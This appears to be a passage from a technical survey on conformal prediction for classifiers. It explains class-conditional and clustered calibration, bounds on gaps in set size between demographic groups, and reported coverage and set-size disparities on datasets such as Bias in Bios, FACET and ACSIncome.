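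The proof requires a causal model that can recover a person's background factors exactly from their features and group, which is a demanding assumption for biographies. Guldogan and colleagues approximated such a model on Bias in Bios by representing each text as numbers, separating out the part associated with gender, and reversing that part to create a counterfactual. With 28 occupations and a coverage target of 97.5%, ordinary sets for the original and counterfactual versions of a person differed by 0.20 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no label in common). Their method reduced this difference to zero, while the average set grew from 3.31 to 3.49 labels. The zero was expected because the test used the same counterfactuals as the method. When they added noise to the counterfactuals, the difference rose to 0.11. The coverage guarantee still holds only on average over everyone, so the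 sets could miss the true occupation more often for women than for men even if no individual's set depended on gender.

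## Calibrating by class, by cluster of classes and by cluster of groups

### One threshold for each class

A pooled threshold can fail a label the same way it fails a demographic group. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) imagine software that lists possible diagnoses for CT scans of the head. Its lists contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time, but they name only common, fairly harmless conditions, such as concussion. They never include bleeding in the brain, even for patients who have it, and average coverage stays high because few patients do.

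They found a milder version of this in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, or labels. With a target of 90%, pooled calibration covered 89.8% of images overall, but 99.2% of the flamingos and only 50.8% of the water jugs.

The conservation law for groups also holds for classes, so very low coverage in a rare class can go unnoticed. If 1% of biographies belong to one occupation, 50% coverage in that occupation lowers overall coverage by only 0.4 percentage points. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) describes the usual pattern as too much coverage for common classes and too little for rare ones.

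Class-conditional calibration gives every label its own threshold. For label y, the developer takes the n_y calibration cases whose true label is y and sets q_y to the ⌈(n_y + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of their scores. The prediction set is then:

C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ q_y }

The software doesn't need the new person's true occupation, gender or race to apply this rule, because it compares each candidate label with that label's own threshold.

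The invented biography discussed earlier scored 0.59 for surgeon, 0.67 for physician, 0.81 for dentist, 0.95 for professor and 0.98 for psychologist, so the pooled threshold of 0.82 let in the first three. If each occupation has its own threshold, say 0.90 for surgeon, 0.85 for physician, 0.55 for dentist, 0.70 for professor and 0.75 for psychologist, the set shrinks to {surgeon, physician}. Dentist drops out because the classifier usually recognises dentists easily, so a real dentist's biography would rarely score as high as 0.81 for dentist. Surgeons are harder to recognise in this example, and their higher threshold keeps "surgeon" in sets where the pooled threshold would have omitted it.

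The ranking argument works within a class just as it does within a group, which gives the guarantee:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every label y

### The nine-example rule

At 90% coverage, class-conditional calibration needs at least nine calibration examples from each class. A class with eight or fewer gets an infinite threshold, so its label enters everyone's prediction set. If a recruiting firm has only six astronauts' biographies to calibrate on, for example, every dentist's and teacher's set will include "astronaut". Under group-conditional calibration, a group with eight members in the calibration set would get useless sets, but other groups' sets would be unaffected.

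Ding and colleagues ran class-conditional calibration on ImageNet with an average of ten calibration images per class, and the average prediction set contained 354 of the 1,000 labels. Most of those labels were included because the number of images per class varies by chance. In a random sample averaging ten images per class, about a third of the classes receive eight or fewer, and their labels go into every set.

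For classes just above the minimum, with 9 to 18 examples, the rule selects the largest score in the class, so a single odd photograph can determine the threshold. With ten examples, coverage for the class falls below 80% if all ten scores come from the lowest 80% of the class's score distribution, which has a probability of 0.8 to the power of 10, or 10.7%. Among 1,000 such classes, we should expect about 107 to have coverage below 80%, even though the guarantee holds for each class, because it averages over possible calibration sets.

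More data reduces the noise. For a class with n_y examples, the standard deviation of its coverage across calibration sets is roughly:

√( α(1 − α) / (n_y + 2) )

At 90% coverage, this is about 3 percentage points with 100 examples and 1 point with 1,000. The Bias in Bios calibration set has 10,000 biographies in ten occupations, so class-conditional calibration is practical there. It would be much less practical for a recruiter with hundreds of job titles.

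### Label-clustered calibration

Ding and colleagues proposed a compromise, in which classes with similar score distributions share a threshold. It works as follows.

1. Split the calibration set at random into two parts. The first is for forming clusters and the second for computing thresholds.
2. In the first part, collect the scores of each class's examples and summarise them by their quantiles at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and at the target coverage rate if that is a different number. The 80% quantile, for example, is the score that 80% of the class's examples do not exceed. Each class is now a short list of numbers.
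3. Put any class with too few examples for this summary into a "null" cluster. At 90% coverage, that means fewer than nine examples in the first part.
4. Group the remaining classes with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its own cluster. Each class has a weight equal to the square root of its number of examples, so that well-measured classes have more influence on the centres.
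5. In the second part, pool the scores of all the examples in a cluster and compute one threshold from them in the usual way. For the null cluster, use the pooled threshold from the whole second part.
6. For a new case, include each label whose score is at or below the threshold of its cluster.

The clusters depend on how hard each occupation is to classify, not on similarity in meaning. Surgeon and photographer could share a cluster if the classifier is about equally unsure of both, while surgeon and physician could be in different clusters.

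The guarantee holds only if the clusters and the thresholds are computed from separate examples. If the same examples were used for both, their scores would have influenced the grouping but a new person's score would not have, so the new score would no longer be equally likely to take any rank among them.

With the null cluster, a rare label no longer enters every prediction set, which was the worst effect of the nine-example rule. But rare classes lose their own coverage guarantee and go back to the pooled threshold, which may have covered them too rarely in the first place.

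A developer has to choose the share of data for clustering and the number of clusters. Ding and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, aiming for at least twice as many clustering examples per class as there are clusters, and an average of about 150 examples per cluster for setting the thresholds. With K classes large enough to cluster, the share for clustering is K/(K + 75), and the number of clusters is half that share times the size of the smallest such class. They designed this rule for hundreds of classes. With ten occupations of 1,000 biographies each, the rule would give 58 clusters, so problems with few classes need another way to choose.

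### What the clusters guarantee

Ding and colleagues prove three results. The first is coverage within each cluster m, where h(Y) is the cluster of the true label:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | h(Y) = m) ≥ 1 − α

The coverage guarantee for each cluster follows from the ranking argument, because a new case from the cluster and the cluster's calibration cases come from the same distribution. This guarantee is stronger than marginal coverage but weaker than coverage for each class. For example, a cluster made up equally of surgeons and photographers could reach 90% coverage overall with 84% for surgeons and 96% for photographers.

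Their second proposition covers an ideal case. If all the classes in a cluster have the same score distribution, every class in it has at least 90% coverage, since it makes no difference which class a calibration score came from. Real clusters never meet this condition exactly, so the third proposition allows for some mismatch. It measures the mismatch by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. To find this distance for two classes, take the share of each class's scores at or below some threshold, and look for the threshold at which the two shares differ most. If no two classes in a cluster are more than ε apart, then for every class y in it:

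P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α − ε

The bound holds because the cluster's score distribution is a weighted average of its classes' distributions, so each class's distribution lies within ε of it. Coverage is the share of true-label scores at or below the threshold, so each class's coverage also lies within ε of the cluster's. With ε = 0.04 and a 90% target, every class in the cluster has at least 86% coverage. In practice, ε is unknown, and a developer with few examples per class can only estimate it roughly.

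### The original experiments

Ding and colleagues compared the three methods on four image datasets with between 100 and 1,000 classes. They measured how far each class's coverage was from 90%, in either direction, and averaged this deviation over the classes. These are the ImageNet results with the simple score, one minus the label's probability:

| Calibration images per class | Pooled: deviation, size | Class-conditional: deviation, size | Label-clustered: deviation, size |
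|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 points, 1.9 labels | 7.7 points, 354.4 labels | 4.9 points, 2.5 labels |
| 20 | 5.2 points, 1.9 labels | 5.4 points, 23.0 labels | 3.9 points, 2.7 labels |
| 50 | 5.3 points, 1.9 labels | 3.4 points, 5.1 labels | 3.1 points, 2.6 labels |
| 75 | 5.2 points, 1.9 labels | 2.8 points, 4.2 labels | 2.8 points, 2.7 labels |

More data did not reduce the deviation of pooled calibration, which comes from real differences between classes. At 75 images per class, class-conditional calibration matched the deviation of clustering but still produced larger sets. The difference in set size was greater on iNaturalist, a dataset of plants and animals in which some classes are far more common than others. With an average of 75 images per class, class-conditional sets averaged 55.3 labels and clustered sets 3.8, although class-conditional calibration had a slightly smaller deviation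 (4.8 points against 5.3).

Clustering helped much less with APS, the score that adds up the probabilities of the higher-ranked labels. On ImageNet, pooled calibration with APS already had a deviation of only 2.6 points, and clustering with 75 images per class reduced it to 2.2. But the APS sets averaged more than 25 labels. Anyone comparing calibration methods should therefore check which score each used.

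From these results, Ding and colleagues recommend pooled calibration when most classes have fewer than about ten examples, clustering when classes average between 20 and 75 examples, and class-conditional calibration when even the rarest class has about 100. They warn that these boundaries depend on the data and the score. They tested classes of objects, scenes and species, and did not measure coverage for any demographic group.

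### Later methods for rare classes

Research since 2023 has concentrated on long-tailed problems, in which a few classes are common and many are rare. Clustering still has to split the calibration data, and *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) points out that this is hardest when the training, calibration and test data are all long-tailed. Rank-calibrated prediction, another alternative from this period, has the same difficulty. It gives each class both a score threshold and a limit on how low its label may rank.

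Several newer methods settle for a weaker guarantee. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, mix the pooled threshold q with each class's own threshold:

mixed threshold for y = w × q_y + (1 − w) × q

A weight w of 0 gives pooled calibration and a weight of 1 gives class-conditional calibration, so the user can choose a balance between small sets and even coverage. The method was tested on 1,081 classes of plants and 8,142 species. It formally guarantees only marginal coverage.

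*Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* instead weights the calibration cases by label to control macro-coverage, the plain average of the classes' coverage, in which a rare occupation counts as much as a common one. This makes it harder to neglect many rare classes at once, but a single class can still have low coverage. If nine of ten occupations had 100% coverage and the tenth had 0%, macro-coverage would still meet a 90% target. *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) clusters the cases themselves by the classifier's internal representation of them. It estimates how common each label is within a cluster, but guarantees only marginal coverage.

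A different approach is to change the classifier. Conformal training adds a penalty for large prediction sets to the training loss, usually with one weight for all classes. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) gives each class its own weight. After every pass through the training data, the method raises a class's weight if its average set size on separate validation data is above the target of one label, and lowers the weight if it is below. Training therefore puts more emphasis on the classes that are hard to classify.

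On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, ordinary training followed by pooled calibration gave sets of 8.30 labels and an average class deviation of 6.90 points. The class-adaptive version reduced these to 3.03 labels and 4.53 points. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online messages sorted by topic, it reduced set size from 5.27 labels to 3.59 and the deviation from 7.75 points to 5.74. A better classifier can therefore improve both set size and class coverage, which no choice of threshold achieved in the ImageNet table. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, only the training data was long-tailed, and the calibration and test sets kept their original balance, so the experiment does not test calibration with few examples of a rare class.

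These classifiers still use one pooled threshold after training, so the guarantee remains marginal. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) notes that conformal training improves the scores, but a guarantee for a class still requires calibration examples of that class.

### Class coverage does not imply group coverage

Suppose that 85% of surgeons are men and that class-conditional calibration gives surgeons exactly 90% coverage. The sets could include "surgeon" for 93% of the men and 73% of the women, because:

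0.85 × 93% + 0.15 × 73% = 90%

The sets would then omit the true occupation for 27% of female surgeons and 7% of male ones. This could happen if the classifier were trained on mostly male surgeons and gave women's biographies lower probabilities for "surgeon". More calibration data would not close this gap, because the class already has 90% coverage.

Class-conditional calibration removes one cause of unequal group coverage, a difference in the groups' mixes of occupations. Suppose a pooled threshold covers a hard occupation 80% of the time and an easy one 95% of the time, for men and women alike. If half of the women and a fifth of the men work in the hard occupation, coverage is 87.5% for women and 92% for men. This 4.5-point gap comes entirely from the mix of occupations. A separate threshold for each occupation would bring coverage to 90% in both occupations, and therefore for both genders.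 A gap between groups can remain after class-conditional calibration only if coverage differs between groups within the same occupation, as it does for the surgeons.

Calibrating separately for each group does not guarantee equal coverage between groups within a class, either. When Gao and colleagues used separate thresholds for women and men on Bias in Bios, coverage still differed by 16.1 percentage points between them within one occupation. They therefore developed a method to protect subgroups within groups.

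Label-clustered calibration protects a group even less, because its guarantee averages over the occupations in a cluster as well as the people in each occupation. Coverage for female surgeons could fall below the target because surgeons are the hardest occupation in their cluster to classify, because women are the harder group to classify among surgeons, or both.

### Clustering demographic groups instead

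Ding and colleagues suggested in 2023 that their procedure could also work for groups, and Liu and colleagues implemented this as group-clustered calibration. The steps are the same, except that the quantiles summarise the scores of each demographic group and k-means clusters similar groups. To build a person's set, the software looks up the person's group, finds its cluster and uses that cluster's threshold for every label. Unlike label-clustered calibration, this method therefore needs the sensitive attribute as an input.

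The guarantee again applies to whole clusters:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | the person's group is in cluster k) ≥ 1 − α

The largest group in a cluster has the most weight in the cluster's average coverage. If FACET's Middle age group (2,144 calibration cases) and its Older group (299) shared a threshold, coverage of 91% for Middle and 83% for Older would average 90%, and the cluster's guarantee would hold. *pintervals* (2026), which presents software for prediction intervals, explains that a group's shortfall depends on how similar its scores are to those of the other groups in the cluster.

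With two groups, clustering gives either pooled calibration, if both groups share a cluster, or group-conditional calibration, if each has its own. Liu and colleagues used two clusters for the two genders in Bias in Bios, so their group-clustered method there is group-conditional calibration with less data for the thresholds, because they used 30% of the calibration set to form the clusters. The group-clustered and group-conditional methods gave slightly different sets, but the difference should not count as evidence about clustering because it reflects the smaller sample and separately tuned score settings.

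Clustering groups makes more sense when there are many small groups, such as combinations of race, age and region, and some have too few cases for a reliable threshold. Sharing a threshold across a cluster could then reduce noise, although it would not fit every group in the cluster exactly. Clustering would help little with the four age groups in FACET and the five racial groups in ACSIncome, because even the smallest group has hundreds of calibration cases.

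### A bound on the set-size gap

The purpose of label-clustered calibration was to even out coverage between classes. Liu and colleagues recommend it for another purpose, which is to reduce differences in set size between demographic groups. Their theoretical case is an upper bound on the set-size gap between any two groups a and b. It uses three quantities:

- r(y, a) is the average set size among members of group a whose true label is y.
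- ε(k, a) is the spread of these averages within cluster k, meaning the largest r(y, a) among the cluster's labels minus the smallest.
- μ(k, a) is the average set size among members of group a whose true label is in cluster k.

The bound is:

set-size gap ≤ max_k ε(k, a) + [ max_k μ(k, a) − min_k μ(k, a) ] + | Σ_y P(Y = y | G = b) × (r(y, a) − r(y, b)) |

The first term is the spread of set sizes within clusters, which is small if the labels in each cluster have similar average set sizes. The second is the spread between clusters. The last term compares members of the two groups who have the same true label, such as female and male surgeons, and averages the differences, weighting each label by its share of group b.

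The proof starts with the average set size that group b would have if its members kept their occupations but got the set sizes that group a's members get in those occupations. The last term is the difference between this hypothetical average and group b's real one. The remaining difference is between group a's average and the hypothetical one. Both are averages of the same numbers, r(y, a), with different weights, because the groups have different mixes of occupations.

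Two weighted averages of the same numbers cannot differ by more than the spread of those numbers. Applying this fact inside each cluster gives the first term, and applying it to the cluster averages gives the second.

An invented example with four occupations in two clusters shows the size of each term. Group a is women and group b is men.

| Occupation | Cluster | Share of women | Share of men | Average size, women | Average size, men |
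|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 1 | 10% | 30% | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Physician | 1 | 30% | 20% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Dentist | 2 | 20% | 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Professor | 2 | 40% | 30% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Women's sets average 1.74 labels and men's 1.79, a gap of 0.05. The spread within clusters is 0.30, which comes from dentist and professor. Women's sets average 2.25 labels in cluster 1 and 1.40 in cluster 2, so the spread between clusters is 0.85. The same-occupation term is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which comes from surgeons. These three terms add up to a bound of 1.21, about 24 times the actual gap.

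Liu and colleagues use the bound to explain how the number of clusters should matter. With one cluster, which is pooled calibration, the spread between clusters is zero, but the spread within the cluster covers all labels and may be large. With one cluster per label, the spread within clusters is zero, but rare labels have noisy thresholds, which can push the cluster averages apart. A moderate number of clusters might keep both terms small. They also argue that group-conditional calibration tends to increase the same-occupation term because it applies different thresholds to women and men in the same occupation, whereas label-clustered calibration applies the same threshold to both.

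### Does a lower bound mean a smaller gap?

A new calibration method can lower the upper bound and still widen the gap. Suppose it gave women an average of 1.9 labels in every occupation and men 1.6. Both spreads would be zero and the same-occupation term would be 0.30. The bound would therefore fall from 1.21 to 0.30, but the gap would rise from 0.05 to 0.30.

The theorem correctly splits a gap into possible sources, but a more basic limitation is that it cannot show that clustering the thresholds makes the gap smaller. Its proof uses only facts about averages, not how the sets were constructed, so the inequality holds for sets from any method and for any division of the labels into clusters. A developer could keep the sets from pooled calibration and obtain a different bound just by redefining the clusters.

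The argument about shared thresholds favours label clustering over group-conditional calibration, but not over pooled calibration, which also applies the same thresholds to women and men. Separate thresholds also do not always widen the set-size gap. They closed it in the earlier example of a classifier that was confidently wrong about one group.

The case for label clustering therefore depends on measurements. Liu and colleagues varied the number of clusters from one to the number of labels on Bias in Bios and on RAVDESS, a set of recordings in which professional actors speak identical short phrases in eight emotions. In RAVDESS, the classifier names the emotion, and the groups are women and men. For each number of clusters, they averaged the set-size gap over ten random splits into calibration and test data. On both datasets the gap was smallest with two clusters. It was clearly larger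 with one, and it grew as the number rose above two.

Liu and colleagues also computed the bound's three terms on RAVDESS. As predicted, the spread within clusters fell and the spread between clusters rose as the number of clusters grew. But the same-occupation term (here, the same-emotion term) was generally the largest, and it produced the dip at two clusters. This is expected because the data were balanced by emotion and gender, so women and men should have nearly the same mix of emotions. When the mixes are identical, the gap equals the same-emotion term exactly, and the two spreads only loosen the bound. The gap was smaller with two clusters, but the trade-off between the two spreads cannot be the reason. The two-cluster thresholds somehow made set sizes more alike for women and men expressing the same emotion, and the theorem does not explain how.

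The differences on Bias in Bios are also small in absolute terms. Liu and colleagues report these gaps for one split:

| Number of clusters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-size gap (labels) | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.057 |

Using two clusters instead of one reduces the gap from 5 extra labels per 100 biographies to about 2.4. With ten clusters, each occupation has its own threshold, and the gap is slightly larger than under pooled calibration. A single split has only about 1,000 test biographies for each gender, so chance alone could produce gaps of this size. The averages over ten splits are more reliable, but their standard errors reach 0.016 labels, which is too large to distinguish the effect of one number of clusters from that of the next.

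Tuning may explain part of the improvement. The results for one and three clusters match those that Liu and colleagues report elsewhere for pooled and label-clustered calibration. Liu and colleagues tuned the score's settings separately for those two methods. A fairer test would keep the settings fixed and change only the clusters.

Label clustering did not reduce the set-size gap in every case. On ACSIncome with two clusters, the largest difference in average set size between racial groups was 0.270 labels, compared with 0.256 under pooled calibration. Liu and colleagues advise developers to measure the gap for several numbers of clusters and keep the promising ones for further testing. This requires a sample with recorded demographic groups, even though the finished system does not use them. The developer should measure the final gap on data that was not used to choose the number of clusters,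 because a small gap in the data used for that choice may be partly due to chance.

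## Disparities measured on images, biographies and tabular records

In most published measurements, group-conditional calibration narrows the coverage gap and widens the set-size gap, as the theory predicts, but the amounts vary widely. Two research teams calibrated separately for women and men on Bias in Bios, and one found a set-size gap of 0.43 labels while the other found 0.009.

Target coverage is 90% unless stated otherwise. These experiments measure both gaps on test cases not used for calibration, and nobody uses the sets to make decisions.

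### Photographs of people

Research on fairness in medical images started with coverage. Lu, Lemay and colleagues worked with skin images in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2022). According to Cresswell and colleagues, Lu's team considered Equalized Coverage a desirable prerequisite for sets that assist doctors, but ran no experiments with doctors. Later work on FACET also measured set size.

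Cresswell and colleagues classified the FACET photographs with CLIP and built the prediction sets with the RAPS score. With 4,000 calibration images and one pooled threshold, coverage differed by 11.4 percentage points between the best- and worst-covered age groups, and average set size differed by 0.75 labels. Separate thresholds for the four age groups cut the coverage gap to 2.6 points but raised the size gap to 3.16 labels. The overall average set size rose only from 2.62 to 2.76 labels.

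A size gap of 3.16 means that prediction sets for some age group averaged more than four labels, because a group with about 90% coverage must average at least 0.9 labels per set. That group was probably Older, for which CLIP was least accurate. CLIP's accuracy differed by 22.2 points across the age groups.

The settings of the score may account for part of this gap. RAPS scores a label as follows:

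s(x, y) = (total probability of the labels ranked above y) + u × p(y | x) + λ × max(0, rank of y − k)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, λ is the size of the penalty, and k is the rank after which the penalty starts. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the classifier's probabilities before the calculation. Tuning gave k = 4. The first two terms never add up to more than 1, so the four most probable labels always score 1 or less. Once a group's threshold reaches 1, all its members get at least four labels. A small rise in the threshold can therefore abruptly lengthen the sets for a group that is hard to classify.

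Cresswell and colleagues also tested average-k prediction, which keeps every label whose probability is above a single cut-off. They adjusted the cut-off until coverage was about 90%, so the method amounts to pooled calibration with the simple score. The coverage gap was 5.8 points and the size gap was 1.10 labels. Compared with RAPS, this method halved the coverage gap without group thresholds but increased the size gap by almost half.

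Liu and colleagues repeated the FACET experiment with an equal number of images from each age group and their own tuning. They added the two clustering methods and backward conformal prediction, which fixes a maximum set size and derives the error rate from it. They raised that maximum until coverage reached the target.

| Calibration | Coverage | Average size | Coverage gap | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
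| Pooled | 89.9% | 2.62 | 10.7 points | 0.74 |
| By group | 89.9% | 2.69 | 3.0 points | 2.68 |
| Label-clustered | 89.1% | 2.92 | 7.5 points | 0.36 |
| Group-clustered | 89.1% | 2.50 | 8.1 points | 1.28 |
| Backward | 90.3% | 3.50 | 8.9 points | 0.05 |

The results for pooled and group-conditional calibration are close to the earlier ones. Compared with pooled calibration, label clustering and the backward method each reduced both gaps, but produced larger sets overall. Liu and colleagues describe the two gaps as in direct tension, but the trade-off theorems do not rule out reducing both, because they concern group thresholds applied to a fixed score.

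Gao and colleagues used the same CLIP model and found much smaller gaps. They cropped each photograph to the person, calibrated on 11,776 images and tested on 4,122. Their RAPS penalty was small (λ = 0.02) and started after the most probable label (k = 1).

| Age group | Share of people | Coverage, pooled | Average size, pooled | Average size, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 18.0% | 91.76% | 1.96 | 1.88 |
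| Middle | 57.2% | 89.65% | 2.07 | 2.09 |
| Older | 4.6% | 88.95% | 2.33 | 1.99 |
| Unknown | 20.3% | 89.82% | 2.38 | 2.71 |

The pooled coverage gap is 2.8 points, about a quarter of what Cresswell and colleagues found. Separate thresholds doubled the size gap from 0.41 to 0.83 labels, again about a quarter of the earlier figure. Overall accuracy cannot explain the difference, because CLIP was right about 70% of the time in both experiments. The cropping, image selection and RAPS settings all changed at once, so it is unclear from the published results which of these changes mattered.

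The Older group's coverage under the pooled threshold is below the target, so a separate threshold should enlarge its prediction sets, but it shrank them by 0.34 labels. The older people in the calibration images must have been easier to classify than those in the test images, which can happen by chance when the test set has only about 190 older people.

Calibrating by group lowered coverage for Older further. Gao and colleagues also computed the thresholds that would give every age group the same average set size, 2.17 labels. For Older, this threshold is below the pooled one, so it covers at most the 88.95% of test images that the pooled threshold covers. It still covers 2.63 points more than the group's own threshold, so the group's own threshold covers at most 86.3%. By the same reasoning, Younger's own threshold covers at least 91.2%. On these test images, calibrating by group therefore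 widened the coverage gap from 2.8 points to at least 4.9. The guarantee for each group allows this because it averages over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn.

To check whether their results depended on one calibration sample, Gao and colleagues recalibrated 20 times, each time on a random 70% of the calibration images. The typical change in a group's average set size when it got its own threshold was 0.18 labels, with a standard deviation of 0.03, close to the 0.17 from the full calibration sample. They used the same test images each time, so the check does not cover chance variation in the test images.

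### Two results from the same biographies

On Bias in Bios, Cresswell and colleagues reduced the coverage gap between women and men from 2.7 percentage points to zero by calibrating separately by gender. The gap in average set size rose from 0.03 to 0.43 labels, with one gender's sets averaging about 1.5 labels and the other's about 1.9. When Gao and colleagues calibrated separately by gender, men's sets averaged 1.014 labels and women's 1.023, a difference of nine labels per thousand biographies.

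The two experiments differed in almost every respect. Cresswell and colleagues left BERT unchanged ("frozen"), whereas Gao and colleagues adjusted ("fine-tuned") the whole of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for the task.

| | Frozen BERT | Fine-tuned DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Training biographies | 50,000 | 185,758 |
| Text used | First 400 characters | Up to 160 tokens (words or parts of words) |
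| Occupations | Ten common ones, without nurse | The ten most frequent |
| Accuracy | 78.9% | 88.9% |
| Score | SAPS | One minus the probability |
| Calibration biographies | 10,000 | 31,764 |
| Test biographies | 2,000 | 79,397 |
| Coverage gap, pooled | 2.7 points | 0.29 points |
| Size gap, pooled | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Size gap, by group | 0.43 | 0.009 |

The values in the last row differ by a factor of almost 50 between frozen BERT and DistilBERT. Much of that difference comes from the pooled coverage gap, which was nine times as large with frozen BERT. Closing the gap with frozen BERT also moved women's and men's average set sizes further apart for each percentage point of coverage, by about 0.15 labels compared with about 0.035 with DistilBERT. The total change with frozen BERT was at least 0.40 labels.

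Separate tuning for women and men does not explain the gap in set size, since Cresswell and colleagues report in their appendix that they used the same SAPS settings for both genders. They tuned the pooled and group-conditional versions separately, but the settings were similar, with a temperature of 0.53 for both and penalties of 0.21 and 0.26. Liu and colleagues found a size gap of 0.47 using the same kind of classifier and the same numbers of biographies, but a lower temperature of 0.40 for the group-conditional version, so the large gap does not depend on one particular setting.

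A smaller calibration set doesn't convincingly explain the 2.7-point coverage gap either, because with about 5,000 calibration biographies per gender, chance typically moves a group's coverage by only about 0.4 points. The test set of 2,000 is a bigger concern, since it leaves the gap uncertain by more than a point.

The choice of score alone does not explain the difference. When Gao and colleagues applied three scores to the same DistilBERT probabilities, giving each gender its own threshold typically changed that gender's average set size by 0.005 labels with the simple score and with SAPS, and by 0.008 with RAPS. In the frozen-BERT experiment, Cresswell and colleagues also tried average-k prediction, which is equivalent to the simple score. The coverage gap was 3.3 points and the average set had 1.52 labels, compared with 1.69 for SAPS. Frozen BERT therefore had more unequal coverage and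 needed larger sets than DistilBERT even when the scores were alike.

This suggests that the classifier is responsible. DistilBERT's most probable label is right for 88.9% of biographies, which almost meets the 90% target. Few biographies need a second label, so women's and men's sets can't differ much in length. Frozen BERT's most probable label is right for only 78.9%, so second and third labels have to cover the other 11 points.

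Another experiment by Gao and colleagues supports this reading. They flattened the DistilBERT probabilities for women's biographies only, which made the classifier less confident about women without changing its ranking of the occupations. At the strongest setting, the pooled coverage gap rose to roughly 1.8 points. With the classifier's ranking still good, separate thresholds closed this gap while widening the difference in average set size by only about 0.055 labels.

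SAPS might still make the weakness of frozen BERT more costly. It gives the most probable label a score of u × p(y | x), and every other label this score:

s(x, y) = (highest probability) + λ × (rank of y − 2 + u)

If the classifier is almost certain of its first choice for many people, their second labels score between 1 and 1 + λ, at a point that depends only on the random number u. With λ = 0.26, raising the threshold by 0.05 within this range adds a second label for about a fifth of these people, chosen at random. The simple score would instead add second labels first where they are most probable, which should gain more coverage per label. Gao and colleagues' comparison of scores does not test this, because their SAPS threshold was 0.58, well below this range.

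Calibrating the frozen-BERT probabilities by gender using the simple score would isolate the effect of SAPS. Explaining why DistilBERT did better would require a separate experiment, because the network, amount of training data, text length and list of occupations all changed together.

The change in set size also depends on the coverage target. With the simple score and a 95% target, the typical change in a gender's average set size was 0.0002 labels instead of 0.005, because women and men happened to need almost the same threshold at that level. Audit results at one target are therefore a poor guide to results at another.

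Liu and colleagues also tried their other methods on the biographies. Group clustering, which here amounts to calibrating by gender, cut the coverage gap from 2.8 points to 0.2, with a size gap of 0.42 labels. Label clustering left the coverage gap at 2.8 points, and the average set grew from 1.68 to 1.81 labels. The backward method reduced the coverage gap to 1.9 points, but its sets averaged 2.50 labels.

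### Income brackets and other tabular records

For ACSIncome, Liu and colleagues used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, with the RAPS score. They calibrated on 20,000 census records and tested on 10,000.

| Calibration | Coverage | Average size | Coverage gap | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 89.8% | 5.35 | 3.2 points | 0.26 |
| By group | 89.5% | 7.16 | 3.9 points | 1.08 |
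| Label-clustered | 89.9% | 5.33 | 3.7 points | 0.27 |
| Group-clustered | 89.8% | 5.37 | 2.9 points | 0.41 |
| Backward | 92.3% | 6.50 | 3.0 points | 0.01 |

Here, group-conditional calibration added almost two brackets to the average set, quadrupled the gap in set size and did not reduce the coverage gap. Sampling error may explain the coverage gap, since some racial groups had only several hundred people in the test set.

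Separate thresholds alone cannot have caused the longer sets. Under the pooled threshold, no racial group can have averaged more than 5.35 + 0.26 = 5.61 brackets. With separate thresholds, none can have averaged fewer than 7.16 − 1.08 = 6.08. The average set therefore grew by at least 0.47 brackets in every group. If the score stays the same, sets can grow only when the threshold rises, and a higher threshold cannot reduce coverage, apart from small effects of the random number u. But overall coverage fell slightly, from 89.8% to 89.5%.

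The score itself must have differed between the two runs. Liu and colleagues tuned RAPS separately for each method, but the settings they report are nearly identical, with temperatures of 0.09 and 0.10 and, for both, a penalty of 0.05 and k = 4. Either the results are extremely sensitive to temperature or something else changed. Until someone reproduces the figure of 7.16, it is not good evidence of how much equal coverage worsens results on tabular data.

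Another way to reduce a coverage gap is to choose a different version of the classifier. In *Fair Prediction Sets Through Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization*, García-Galindo, López-De-Castro and Armañanzas search over a classifier's settings for versions that give both short sets and a small coverage gap. They keep every version that no other beats on both measures. Their datasets include Adult Income and COMPAS, which records criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. The table gives some of their averages over ten runs, with average set size first and coverage gap in percentage points second.

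| Data, classifier and target | Without the search | Candidate with the shortest sets | Candidate with the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression, 80% | 1.28, 1.7 | 1.26, 2.4 | 1.29, 1.2 |
| COMPAS, decision tree, 95% | 2.00, 0.0 | 1.75, 2.0 | 1.80, 0.6 |
| Adult Income, logistic regression, 80% | 1.57, 3.4 | 1.49, 1.9 | 1.53, 0.3 |
| Adult Income, random forest, 80% | 1.24, 7.8 | 1.21, 6.8 | 1.39, 3.3 |
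| Nursery, random forest, 80% | 0.80, 3.7 | 0.80, 3.9 | 0.92, 0.5 |

Before the search, the decision tree on COMPAS gave every defendant a set containing both possible labels. Coverage was therefore 100% for everyone and the gap was zero, but the sets were useless. The search found settings that gave about a fifth of defendants a single label or none, with a gap of 0.6 points.

On Adult Income, every logistic regression candidate in the table has both shorter sets and a smaller coverage gap than the ordinary version. With the random forest, however, halving the gap added an average of 0.16 labels to each person's set. The COMPAS differences for logistic regression are too small to interpret, because the gap varied by about 0.8 points from run to run.

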